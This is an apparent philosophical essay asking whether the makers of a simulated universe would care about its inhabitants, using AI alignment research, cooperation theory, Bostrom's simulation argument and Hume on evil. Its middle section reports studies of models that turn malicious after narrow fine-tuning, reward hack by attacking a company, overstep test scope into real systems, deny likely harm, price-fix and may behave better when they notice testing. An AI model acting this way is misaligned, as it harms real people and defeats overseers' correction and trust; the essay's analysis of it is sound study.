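Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another cares about "schmonesty", Carlsmith's name for a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in every test. The two concepts might lead to different behaviour in some situations, but the second AI may never meet those situations, and if it does, the result may be odd without being catastrophic. Two people probably don't have exactly the same concept of honesty either, and you could reasonably trust both.

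How much a difference between an AI's concept and ours matters depends on how the AI uses the concept. Software that recognises cats can make mistakes no human would make and still sort nearly all your photographs correctly. But if you asked it for the most cat-like image possible, a small error in its concept of a cat could produce something bizarre. Carlsmith thinks that following a rule against lying or seizing power is more like sorting photographs, because the AI only has to reject options that break the rule, while choosing the best possible future is more like producing the most cat-like image.

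A simulator could use its values to rule out options or as a goal to maximize. If it rejects any option that it classes as killing people, most cities would be safe even if its idea of a person were fairly alien. But a slight difference between its concept of "flourishing" and ours could be fatal if it rearranges its whole universe to contain as much flourishing as possible.

But part of Carlsmith's optimism doesn't apply to a simulator. Carlsmith mainly discusses AIs of intermediate ability that follow instructions. Humans can restrict these AIs' options, and the AIs may hold back because an attempt to seize power could fail. People in a simulation can't restrict the simulator's options, and it has no reason to fear that they will defeat it. Carlsmith calls it "extremely scary" to rely on alien drives even in the AIs we might build.

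### Consistent preferences

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether language models have values or merely repeat opinions from their training text. The paper has a model pick the outcome it prefers from each of many pairs, then checks whether a single ranking can account for the answers.

*Utility Engineering* reports that the choices of more capable models fit a consistent scale of value increasingly well. Random choices would often be inconsistent. If a model chose at random between each pair of three outcomes, A, B and C, its answers could form eight patterns. Two of these are circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse. No ranking fits a circular pattern, so random answers would be inconsistent for a quarter of all triples on average.

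Some of the values were unpleasant. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made choices that implied a life in Pakistan was worth more than one in China, and a life in China more than one in the United States. Its choices also implied that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny ranking people by country if you ask it directly, so a model's stated values can differ from the ones its choices imply.

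However, these choices are also verbal, since the model picked between sentences and nobody lived or died as a result. A novelist could answer hundreds of such questions consistently on behalf of a character without sharing any of the character's wishes. To establish that the ranking motivates the model, researchers would have to show that the model acts on it even when this means giving up something else it is trying to get.

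If the trend continued, a simulator's preferences would be very consistent. The simulator would then be easier to predict once we knew some of its preferences, but consistency wouldn't make it kind, since Gibbard's Caligula is perfectly consistent too.

### Narrow training and broad changes

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues described what they called emergent misalignment. They gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. The examples didn't mention ethics. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time when asked a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. It wrote, for instance, that AIs should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave malicious answers to these questions.

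In a control experiment, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a class on security. The training had no such effect, although the code was the same. The effect seems to depend on what sort of character would write the code in each case. In human writing, someone who quietly sabotages a beginner's program is more likely than most people to be nasty in other ways, and the model appears to have learned that these traits go together.

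On this reading, the model resembles humans in that its vices occur together as ours do. Its knowledge of right and wrong presumably survived the training, since the 6,000 pieces of code contain nothing that would correct or erase it. Yet a small change in training was enough to alter its conduct, which suggests that knowing right from wrong doesn't ensure good conduct.

Anthropic found something similar in 2026 with reward hacking, which is getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it as intended. Researchers gave models a simulated test that they couldn't pass honestly but could pass by attacking an outside company. None of the eight ordinary models attacked the company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to reward hack did in 38% of runs. The sample was small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 52%.

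We can't extend these results to a simulator that never learned from human text, because the link between sloppy cheating and wider malice may exist only in human writing and in systems trained on it. The more general lesson probably does extend further. If a mind's motives depend on the details of how it came about, we can know a lot about its abilities and still know little about its motives.

### Knowing about harm and going on

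Experiments on how a model behaves are more informative when the model could do real damage, and four accidents came close to being such experiments. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

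Anthropic at first thought that the models had simply believed the instructions, but after a closer look it concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Claude Mythos 5 was the worst case. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps.

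The researchers also restarted the model from a point just before it committed to the harmful plan, and added signs that its target was real. The share of runs in which it noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs whether or not the signs were added. When the model admitted in later questioning that it might be doing harm, and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it stopped or scaled back in only 7% of cases. In 56%, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated.

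This looks a lot like the amoralist, but something did hold the model back once it had no room for doubt that the target was real. When an added line stated plainly that the target was on the public internet, the model always abandoned that route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It may have been held back by a weak concern for strangers, or only by a learned rule against touching real systems, and these would produce the same behaviour.

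Reminders had a similar pattern. A message telling the model to leave other people's systems alone stopped it 90% of the time when the message was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns had followed. This fits Pachocki's explanation that a model that starts with generally good thoughts can, with enough training on very hard goals, learn to distort those thoughts until they permit whatever achieves the goal.

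Another Claude model, Fable 5, described price-fixing as unethical and then found reasons to engage in it during a simulated business test. Knowing and saying that price-fixing was wrong did not determine what the model did. Still, Anthropic found no sign in the four incidents that the models had any goal beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's view that AI systems will have strange goals, though a model can do harm without such goals while trying to finish a task.

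Anthropic's attempt to recreate the situation artificially produced the most uncomfortable result for people in a simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. In all of these runs, the model had written that the systems or people it was dealing with were fake. A simulator doesn't need to convince itself that the people in the threatened city are fake, because it knows they are simulated.

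The comparison is limited because the people in these tests were fake and could not suffer, whereas we assume that the simulator's city is full of conscious people. But the incidents show that wanting to finish a task can affect whom a reasoner regards as real. A simulator in the middle of an economic study could have the same reason to conclude that its subjects' pain doesn't count.

When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5, the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether later models improved because of better training or because they notice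 when someone is testing them. If they improved because they notice, their good conduct in tests is closer to moral talk than to moral motivation.

### Good conduct from weak systems

How dangerous an AI system is depends on its abilities as well as its motives, and it is easy to mistake limited abilities for good motives. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by acting on aims or dispositions their developers didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards or to training in good behaviour.

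The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own report, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it. Their reason matters more here than their verdict, because a simulator's abilities have no limit that would protect the people inside its simulation.

evhub (2025) is more optimistic about current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub considers most of them "pretty well aligned". evhub would find it a close call between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want, and would probably pick Claude. However, evhub is very worried about future systems.

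In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90% confident that today's AIs try to do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If so, RohanS gives about an 80% chance that this will stay true up to early superintelligences, so the chance of both is about 72%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, asked in response whether the first claim is also true of human slaves. The comparison matters because people under someone else's control can do what is expected of them nearly all the time without sharing their owner's aims, and we would learn what they wanted only when they were free.

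Nobody has a settled way to find out in advance whether a vastly more intelligent AI would share human moral motivations. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report how their models do on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

All these systems also learned from human writing. A simulator that learned from its own makers' writing might resemble them as closely as Claude resembles us, but that would help the city only if the makers cared about people they had simulated.

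## Whether cooperation makes advanced beings benevolent

If a simulator's values come from the civilisation that produced it, we need to know whether such a civilisation would be kind. Facal argues that it probably would. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Only cooperative civilisations can build simulated universes.
2. Cooperative civilisations become benevolent, and their moral circle (the range of beings whose interests they take into account) widens, probably far enough to include conscious beings in a simulation.
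3. Benevolent simulators would probably not inflict widespread suffering on such beings.
4. Our world contains widespread suffering.
5. So we probably don't live in a simulation.

If cooperation makes civilisations benevolent, conclusion (6) is false, because a simulator's history would give us a reason to expect it to have something like human moral motives. This holds whatever our suffering shows about simulators.

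Gualeni (2021), in *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, calls a similar idea the "posthuman morality hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, a technologically mature civilisation is probably morally mature too, and would think it a basic duty to respect any being that can express its own interests, whatever that being is made of. Gualeni draws a different conclusion from it. Kind creators might be running their first simulation with beings that matter morally, might expect to learn enough from it to outweigh our suffering, or might have forgotten that it was running.

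Gualeni relies mainly on the fact that philosophers increasingly write about what we owe to robots and other artificial beings, but this is weak evidence of how a whole civilisation would behave. Gualeni also excludes cruel and careless creators from the start, partly because they would be a "sterile and hopeless" explanation of our suffering, but a hopeless explanation can still be true. Facal at least proposes a cause of benevolence that we can examine.

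### Concern for partners

Facal argues that malevolent beings couldn't cooperate for long, so any species that comes to depend on cooperation must develop some altruism. Research on human evolution gives this some support. *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello, Melis and colleagues, 2012) proposes that our ancestors came to need each other to get food. It compares this to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can each catch a hare alone but need each other to catch a much more valuable stag. Each hunter therefore has a reason to keep the other healthy and willing to hunt.

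This may have begun with scavenging about two million years ago, when it took several people to keep other carnivores away from a large carcass. The others might drive off anyone who tried to keep all the meat, and they could choose different partners next time.

Tomasello and colleagues also describe an experiment in which two chimpanzees could get food only by pulling both ends of a rope at once. They often succeeded when each had a separate pile of food. When the food was in a single pile in the middle, the dominant chimpanzee often took everything, the other lost interest, and cooperation broke down. Pairs of three-year-old children cooperated readily in both situations. In another study, children shared more equally when they had earned a reward together than when they had worked side by side or done nothing, whereas chimpanzees rarely shared in any of these cases.

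Depending on others may well have made humans kinder to each other. But on this account, people care about partners they need and could lose. The weaker chimpanzee was such a partner, because it could refuse to pull the rope. The simulator needs the people in the threatened city for its economic study, but like a farmer's hens, they can't refuse to take part.

Tomasello and colleagues think that concern for partners spread to the whole group because groups had to compete with one another. That would explain loyalty to one's own group, but not kindness to outsiders. Facal relies on a further idea from Tomasello, that when a group grew and split, its members went on treating each other well as parts of the same tribe. But the simulator and the people in the city have no tribe in common.

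Facal draws on the philosopher Peter Singer's book *The Expanding Circle* (1981), which argues that our moral circle cannot justifiably stop expanding until it includes every being able to feel pleasure or pain. But Singer relies on ethical reasoning to expand the circle this far, because evolution by itself favours our relatives. A simulator, like an amoralist, could understand that reasoning without being moved to act on it.

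### When cheating pays

Beings that don't care about each other can also cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single game, a player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does.

Now suppose they play repeatedly, and each will cooperate until the other defects and then defect for ever. Let w be how much each round counts compared with the one before. It is less than 1 if the players are impatient or the game might end. A player who always cooperates gets 3 every round, worth 3/(1 − w) in total. One who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good if

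w ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2

So two entirely selfish players can cooperate as long as the next round counts at least half as much as this one. Facal could reply that real partners can't watch each other all the time, and that it is easier to work with someone who cares about you. That makes benevolence a likely result of cooperation, but not a necessary one.

Stable cooperation needn't be fair either. The online essay *Coalition Dynamics as Morality* points out that players can enforce "weird equilibria" in the repeated game. For example, one player could defect every second round, demand that the other always cooperate, and threaten to defect forever if the other refuses. The exploited player averages 1.5 a round, which is better than the 1 a round it would get if both always defected. If each round counts at least 85% as much as the one before, neither player gains by breaking this arrangement.

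The 1 in the formula is what a defector gets per round once the other player retaliates. As one player becomes more powerful, retaliation hurts that player less, and this number rises. If it rises to 2, the stronger player must value the next round at least two thirds as much as this one for cooperation to be worthwhile, and if it rises to 2.5, four fifths as much. Once it reaches 3, retaliation leaves the stronger player no worse off than cooperation did, so no amount of patience makes cooperation worthwhile.

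In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a simulator can take what it wants from the people in its simulated city every round, and nothing they do will reduce its payoff. Tomasello and colleagues object that the prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of most real cooperation and prefer the stag hunt. But the stag hunt doesn't give the simulator a reason to treat these people well either, because a hunter treats a partner well in order to catch the stag, and the simulator can get what it wants without their help.

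This calculation is about incentives, but a motive can outlast the incentive that produced it. One theory that Tomasello and colleagues discuss is that humans are kind to strangers because we evolved in small groups, where the people we helped were mostly relatives or could return the favour. We still have those feelings, although many of the people we now help are unrelated to us and can't return the favour. A simulator descended from social beings might likewise have kept its ancestors' compassion after it stopped needing anyone. It would also have a reason to protect that compassion, because agents usually have reason to protect their final goals. It is unclear whether such compassion would extend to beings that were never its partners and could never retaliate.

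### Slaves and hens

Human history offers some evidence about this. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer, 2016) reports that Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Torture was once a normal method of investigation, but most of the world has abolished it. Aristotle saw nothing wrong with going to war to capture slaves, but slavery is now illegal in every country.

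Facal cites Huemer's work as evidence that the moral circle widens, but Huemer doesn't attribute this to cooperation. He thinks values have become more liberal because liberal values are objectively correct and humanity is slowly discovering this. If so, a simulator might discover the same values without ever having cooperated with anyone. But moral realism alone doesn't guarantee that it would care about what it discovered.

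A less flattering explanation is that many groups gained rights when denying those rights began to hurt the people in power. Workers could strike, colonies could rebel, and women could disrupt public life until they got the vote. Such gains fit the repeated game, because the stronger side could no longer take what it wanted without retaliation.

Abolition is harder to explain this way. Enslaved people revolted, most successfully in Haiti, but many people in Britain also campaigned against slavery and stopped buying sugar that slaves had grown. They had little to fear from slaves on distant islands and little to gain from freeing them. This is good evidence that human concern can extend to people who have no power over us. But slavery had lasted for thousands of years, often in societies whose free members cooperated well, such as ancient Athens, where citizens governed themselves by voting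 and silver from mines worked by slaves helped to pay for the fleet.

Farmed animals are a closer match for the people in the city, because they can't rebel, bargain or leave. Humans kill tens of billions of land animals a year for food, and keep many of them in conditions that most people would find horrible to watch. Facal rightly counts animal welfare movements and animals' legal rights as signs of moral progress. But the graphs Facal uses to measure the moral circle show war deaths, murders, how often people write about rights, and the spread of democracy, women's suffrage and bans on torture and slavery. Apart from some of the writing about rights, these are all about how humans treat other humans. The graphs leave out the number of animals in intensive farms, which has risen over the past century.

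Most people who eat meat dislike seeing an animal in pain, and many are devoted to their dogs. But they rarely think about hens, and cheap eggs are useful to them. Gualeni notes that people justify intensive farming by reasoning that the benefits outweigh the harm, and that benevolent creators might make us suffer for the same reason. A simulator could be as kind as an ordinary person and still let the city collapse for the sake of its study.

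Like slaves and unlike hens, we can describe our suffering and argue against it. This ability may have helped the abolitionists, who published the life stories of people who had escaped slavery. But it would help us only if the simulator was listening, and it might find our best arguments as simple as we find a hen's squawk.

### A single example

Even if human history showed a steady growth in compassion, it would be evidence from only one species. Huemer gives the dates on which 49 countries abolished slavery, but these cases aren't independent, because the countries traded with and put pressure on each other, and their citizens read the same books.

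One example can teach us only a little about how many cooperative species become kind to the powerless. Suppose we start by treating every proportion, from none to all, as equally likely. The probability that the next species becomes kind is then 1/2. If we count humans as a success, it rises to 2/3, and if we count them as a failure, it falls to 1/3. The starting assumption is arbitrary, and whether humans count as a success depends on whether we judge them by the abolition of slavery or by their treatment of farmed animals.

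Facal expects a civilisation more advanced than ours to have had longer to widen its moral circle, but technology may advance faster than compassion. If Europeans had learned to build simulated universes in 1750, for example, they would have done so while still buying and selling people.

A simulator might also have no social past. Facal thinks that a lone malevolent person probably couldn't simulate a universe, because it would take the resources of many people. That is reasonable for a person, but a single artificial mind could control all the computers on a planet. It could do the work of a billion engineers by running a billion copies of itself, which would cooperate because they all wanted the same thing. Humans needed trust and sympathy to work together partly because their goals differed. If social beings made the mind, they might have given it their compassion, but cooperation among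 its copies would not produce any.

### Equals and superiors

So far we have assumed that a simulator has no one to fear. But it may have rivals in its own world, or there may be beings as far above it in power as it is above us. It might then follow rules that powerful beings could all agree on, much like the norms of Bostrom's cosmic host. Critch (2026) tries to work out some of these rules in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*.

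Critch starts from an idea of the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose you and a friend agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow but forgot to choose a time and place, and now you can't contact each other. You will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each of you expects the other to. People call such an obvious choice a Schelling point.

Now imagine asking members of every plausible civilisation whether stealing is good or bad. They can't talk to each other, but they all know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. Critch calls an action "Schelling-good" if the most common answer would be "good", and argues that stealing is Schelling-bad:

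1. Any group needs some control over its resources in order to plan, so it's easy to see why a civilisation would have a norm against stealing.
2. It's hard to describe a thriving civilisation in which stealing in general is considered good.
3. Intelligent beings everywhere could notice this difference, and expect others to notice it.
4. So each would answer "bad", expecting the others to do the same.

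The same reasoning applies between civilisations, since they too can gain from trade and lose from war. Critch doesn't claim that everyone obeys these norms. In some communities where Critch had lived, everyone would have said that the expected answer about sex before marriage was "bad", but most of them were having it anyway. Still, Critch thinks a being with almost any goal has some reason to follow such norms, because doing so makes others more willing to cooperate with it and less likely to treat it as a threat.

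One of several objections from readers was that a civilisation that robs outsiders would treat stealing as two separate questions, and would answer that stealing from your own group is bad and stealing from others is good. Critch replied that the groups belong to a larger system, which does better if they don't steal from each other. This is a good reply if the groups can help or harm one another, but a simulator and its simulation don't affect each other the way two trading nations do.

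Another commenter, Wei Dai, described routinely shutting down AI coding agents and taking back their computing resources. A civilisation of countless agents all serving one superintelligence might do this constantly without ever thinking of it as a moral issue. If so, the example of stealing may be obvious only to beings with a history like ours. A Parisian reader's answer to the meeting puzzle suggests a similar worry, since the reader thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame rather than the Eiffel Tower.

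The most important objection for the city concerns differences in power. One reader thought that norms of cooperation obviously make sense between beings of similar power, but doubted that they would stop a vastly powerful being from trampling on a very weak one. Another suggested that "good" is the Schelling answer to whether exploiting conscious beings with no power is good or bad. Critch disagreed, arguing that any being might become powerless one day and would want a kind of "cosmic insurance". Critch was less sure of a norm against such exploitation than of the norm against stealing, and not at all sure how widely powerful beings would obey it.

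Sparing the city as insurance makes sense for a selfish simulator only if it raises the simulator's own chance of receiving mercy by enough. Suppose sparing the city means giving up 2 units of whatever the simulator values, there is a 5% chance that it will one day be at the mercy of a stronger being, and mercy would then be worth 100 units to it. If sparing the city raised the chance of mercy from zero to certainty, the expected benefit would be 0.05 × 100 = 5 units, more than the simulator gave up. But if it raised the chance by only 10 percentage points, the expected benefit would be 0.05 × 0.10 × 100 = 0.5 units, and a selfish simulator would refuse. The effect could be that small because the stronger being might never learn what happened to the city, or might not care.

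Critch also thinks it reasonably likely that beings outside our world are watching us and judging how we treat other conscious beings. A simulator could suspect the same about its own world and cancel the earthquake to make a good impression. This would save the city, but the motive wouldn't be the human moral one that conclusion (6) is about. If the simulator became certain that nobody was watching, it would have no reason to cancel the next earthquake.

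## What the makers of a simulated universe would want

The best-known argument that we may be living in a simulation depends on what its makers would want. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of these claims is true:

- Almost no civilisation at our level survives to become "posthuman", which means having most of the technology that the laws of physics allow.
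- Almost no posthuman civilisation is interested in running ancestor-simulations, which cover the whole mental history of humankind.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

He assumes that a computer would be conscious if it copied the workings of a human brain in enough detail. The rest is arithmetic. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in ancestor-simulations and can afford them, and N_I the average number that an interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people like us who live in simulations is then

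f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

Bostrom expects N_I to be enormous. He estimates that simulating every human mind so far would take at most about 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations a second, enough to simulate a million human histories each second.

Suppose one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those is interested in simulating histories like ours, and each interested one runs a million. There are then 1,000 simulated histories for every real one, and 99.9% of people like us live in simulations. With the other numbers unchanged, that share would fall to half if only one posthuman civilisation in 100,000 were interested.

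Bostrom uses a narrow rule of indifference to get from this fraction to your own chances. If 60% of people carry a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effect, and you haven't been tested, you should think it 60% likely that you carry it. The rule applies only to the question of which person you are, so it avoids the problems caused by dividing up possible goals in different ways.

### Who would be left to run one

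The simulation argument leaves open the possibility that almost nobody wants to simulate people like us. Bostrom describes one way this could happen. Advanced civilisations might all conclude that ancestor-simulations are wrong because the people in them suffer. They would also need an effective ban, since a few rich individuals could otherwise run vast numbers of simulations. Bostrom isn't sure they would reach this conclusion, because we tend to think it is very good that the human race exists.

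Or posthumans might lose the desire to run simulations. They might know too much to learn anything from us, and they could get pleasure more efficiently by stimulating their brains directly. This weakens the suggestion, made by a commenter under "Evidence for simulation", that our designer wanted pleasure, because a designer who wanted only that would hardly need us.

If we live in a simulation, our makers belong to whatever minority was willing to run one. Suppose 99 posthuman civilisations in 100 ban ancestor-simulations out of compassion and the remaining one runs a million. Everyone in a simulation then lives in one made by the civilisation that didn't share the others' scruples. So even if Facal and Gualeni are right that advanced civilisations are usually benevolent, people in a simulation can't assume that their own makers are typical. The makers may not be callous, though, as they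 may agree with Bostrom that a human race is worth having.

### Makers descended from people like us

Bostrom's simulators are the "advanced descendants" of an original race, and they simulate their ancestors or people like their ancestors. This weakens the claim that the simulators would be alien. If their ancestors were much like us, those ancestors cared for helpless children and depended on their neighbours, so the simulators' history included the likely causes of human compassion.

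But the descendants could have changed a great deal. Bostrom suggests that posthumans may find many human desires silly, and they might be machines that kept little of what their builders cared about. An interest in their ancestors wouldn't show that they shared human moral motivations, since it could come from nostalgia or from a purely practical wish to know what other civilisations tend to build.

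The blogger Philosophy Bear thinks our simulators may well be humanity's "value function descendants", beings with roughly our values, perhaps made consistent. If so, how we treat any conscious beings we simulate is evidence about how our own makers treat us. Philosophy Bear compares this to an ethics exam at the end of history, in which people like us decide how people like us will be treated. The comparison works only if malign AI doesn't take over first, and how humanity treats farmed animals suggests that we might fail the exam.

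### Why anyone would bother

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, doubts that anyone would run such simulations in large numbers. If the makers were doing research, it isn't clear why they would simulate a whole world instead of a small part of it for a short time. Doing it for recreation would be "rather sadistic". The machines in the film *The Matrix* use people as a power supply, but feeding people would take more energy than the machines got from them.

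One could reply that nobody knows what simulators want and that some of them might do it anyway. Godfrey-Smith thinks this reply weakens the simulation argument more than it seems to. The argument is supposed to start from our ordinary picture of the world, including what intelligent agents are likely to want, and show that this picture gives us reason to doubt our situation. Someone who gives this reply has stopped relying on that picture.

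Chalmers (2024) argues in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* that simulators would have the same sorts of reasons as people who run simulations today, such as science, engineering and prediction. For example, they could simulate universes with different laws to learn what kinds of universe are possible. Chalmers accepts that ethics, expense or lack of interest could outweigh these reasons, but points out that the simulation argument already allows for that.

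People mostly run simulations because they need to know what would happen and can't easily try it, as when engineers simulate a hurricane hitting a bridge. Any agent that has goals, doesn't know everything and has computing power to spare is in a similar position. By the shared-cause test, we can therefore expect even a mind with very alien goals to run simulations of some kind, without projecting our own curiosity onto it.

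Chalmers gives a sound reason to expect simulations, but a much weaker one to expect simulations full of conscious people like us. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let’s Hope We’re Not Living in a Simulation*, notes that our own planet-sized simulations, such as climate models, include people only as aggregates. Someone simulating an earthquake to learn how it affects prices might not need to simulate anyone feeling it.

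The two philosophers also disagree about the probabilities. Chalmers suggests that even a sceptic should give a 10% chance that conscious humanlike simulations are possible and a 10% chance that someone would make many of them, which together give a 1% chance that most humanlike beings live in simulations. In *Simulation Scenarios* (2024), Godfrey-Smith accepts the first figure but thinks the chance is far less than 1% that anyone would find it feasible and worthwhile to create billions of people with everyday experiences such as hot showers and skateboard crashes. He adds that the harder the project is, the more strongly someone must want to do it.

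Because we use simulations for both research and entertainment, Greene (2018) concludes in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that a simulation containing us is at least as likely to be for research. Expecting simulators to want entertainment projects more of our own psychology onto them, because enjoying other people's dramas probably depends on social feelings that an alien mind may lack. Research also needs far more simulations. One run of the First World War is enough for entertainment, but finding out what caused it takes many runs with different starting conditions. If half of all makers ran one simulation each for entertainment and half ran 1,000 each for research, 99.9% of simulated populations would be research subjects.

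Greene also argues that large departures from the laws of physics would make a historical simulation useless for research. If so, makers who wanted reliable results would have a reason to let the earthquake hit the city, even if they pitied the people in it. Greene warns that such makers might also shut down a simulation whose inhabitants are about to run simulations of their own, because these could use too much computing power. Programmers today usually end a program that runs out of resources instead of modifying it. But Greene treats a shutdown as one possibility among many and admits that advanced programmers may work differently.

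### What suffering suggests about the makers

Makers who simulate a world to understand earthquakes could be kind, indifferent or cruel, so we may not be able to tell from a simulation's purpose whether its makers care about the inhabitants. But the inhabitants can also look for evidence in the world the makers chose to run.

In Part X of Hume's *Dialogues*, Philo and Demea describe how the strong prey on the weak, and how people who escape real dangers invent imaginary ones. Philo concedes that all this might be consistent with an infinitely powerful, wise and good creator, but says that nobody who started from the facts would infer one.

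Part XI is about what the facts do suggest. Philo names four sources of suffering that look avoidable:

- Pain drives animals to act, when a loss of pleasure might have worked as well.
- General laws run the world without exceptions.
- Creatures have barely enough strength and skill to survive.
- Nature works inaccurately, so that rain comes as drought in one year and flood in another.

Philo thinks that even if the world needs general laws, its creator could make secret exceptions to them. For example, a few small touches to Caligula's brain in infancy might have made him a good emperor. Philo concludes that the first cause is probably neither good nor malicious, because the world mixes order and pleasure with needless pain.

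Philo reaches this conclusion by assuming that causes resemble their effects, so a world that mixes good and evil can't have a purely good or purely malicious cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humean Arguments from Evil against Theism* notes that many philosophers now reject this principle, and it looks doubtful, since gentle people can write violent novels. The entry also criticises Philo for considering only hypotheses in which the world has a creator. That objection doesn't apply here, because a simulation has a maker by definition.

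The philosopher Paul Draper has developed a version that compares how well different hypotheses predict what we find, without relying on Philo's principle. Biology leads us to expect that pleasure and pain will help organisms to survive and reproduce, and they often do. Warm sunlight feels pleasant and gives us vitamin D, and rotten food smells disgusting. A creator who didn't care about us would have no moral reason to disturb this pattern, but we might expect a good one to do so, for instance by sparing animals from agony that teaches them nothing.

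Schwitzgebel applies similar reasoning to simulators. If they can't intervene, they are pathetic, since anyone who creates billions of conscious people should be able to help them. But beings that can build a world can probably adjust it. For example, they could have given Hitler a heart attack without anyone suspecting a miracle. So they probably prefer not to intervene. They might be scientists who treat us as laboratory animals, or artists who put us through horrors to impress an audience. Schwitzgebel concludes that all the evil in a simulated world would seem to reflect either cruelty or "callous disregard".

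This is harsher than Philo's verdict, although the evidence is much the same. Philo compares the source of our world to a blind nature, which nobody can blame for not caring. Schwitzgebel thinks simulators owe us benevolence because they chose to create us, and that suffering is worse when it comes from their neglect than when it comes from unthinking natural forces. That judgement relies on human morality. It may be correct, but the makers might not recognise any such obligation.

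Philosophy Bear imagines a maker who defends herself. She received limited computing power for research, and a blissful world would ruin her results. She has made sure that every life in the simulation is worth living, so the choice was between these lives and none. In another scenario, the makers want to create as many different happy people as possible. They have run out of people who could grow up in paradise, so they simulate harder childhoods and provide a pleasant afterlife. In a third, they want to resurrect everyone who ever died, as the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov hoped to do, and can recreate a personality only by simulating the life that formed it.

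### An example with numbers

The table compares three kinds of makers who have already decided to simulate people. The figures in the middle columns are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. "A world like ours" means one in which pleasure and pain mostly follow biology and nobody visibly intervenes.

| Makers | Starting probability | Chance of a world like ours | Probability given a world like ours |
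| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caring | 1/3 | 5% | 10% |
| Indifferent | 1/3 | 40% | 80% |
| Cruel | 1/3 | 5% | 10% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two numbers before it, divided by the sum of those products for all three rows. For caring makers this is (1/3 × 0.05) / (1/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.40 + 1/3 × 0.05), or 10%. Cruel makers get the same figure because a world like ours would be as surprising from them as from caring ones, since makers who wanted us to suffer could easily have left out pleasures such as warm sunlight.

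The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. Someone who begins 80% sure that the makers care, and splits the remaining 20% equally between the other two possibilities, ends up 47% sure that they care and 47% sure that they are indifferent.

In the same example, suppose one of Philosophy Bear's scenarios is true of a quarter of caring makers, so that some constraint or plan makes them as likely as indifferent makers to run a world like ours. The chance that caring makers would run such a world then rises from 5% to about 14%. If caring and indifferent makers were equally likely to begin with, the chance that our makers care rises from 10% to about 23%. Such a scenario therefore has only a limited effect unless it was already fairly likely to be true.

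### Reasons we could not see

The 5% figure for caring makers depends on our being able to tell, at least roughly, what a caring maker would do. Sceptical theists deny that we can tell what God would do. They hold that a far greater mind could easily have good reasons for permitting evil, and that we would never notice those reasons.

Stephen Wykstra brought this idea back into philosophy in 1984. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, Wykstra's basic point is that failing to see something is good evidence of its absence only if you would probably have seen it if it were there. A doctor who drops a needle can't conclude that it has no bacteria on it just by looking, because bacteria are too small to see. Philosophers call this kind of mistaken conclusion a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect that is hard to see.

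William Rowe gave the example of a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire. It is hard to think of anything good that required this. Wykstra replies that our understanding is to God's as an infant's is to its parents', and that an infant cannot judge its parents' plans.

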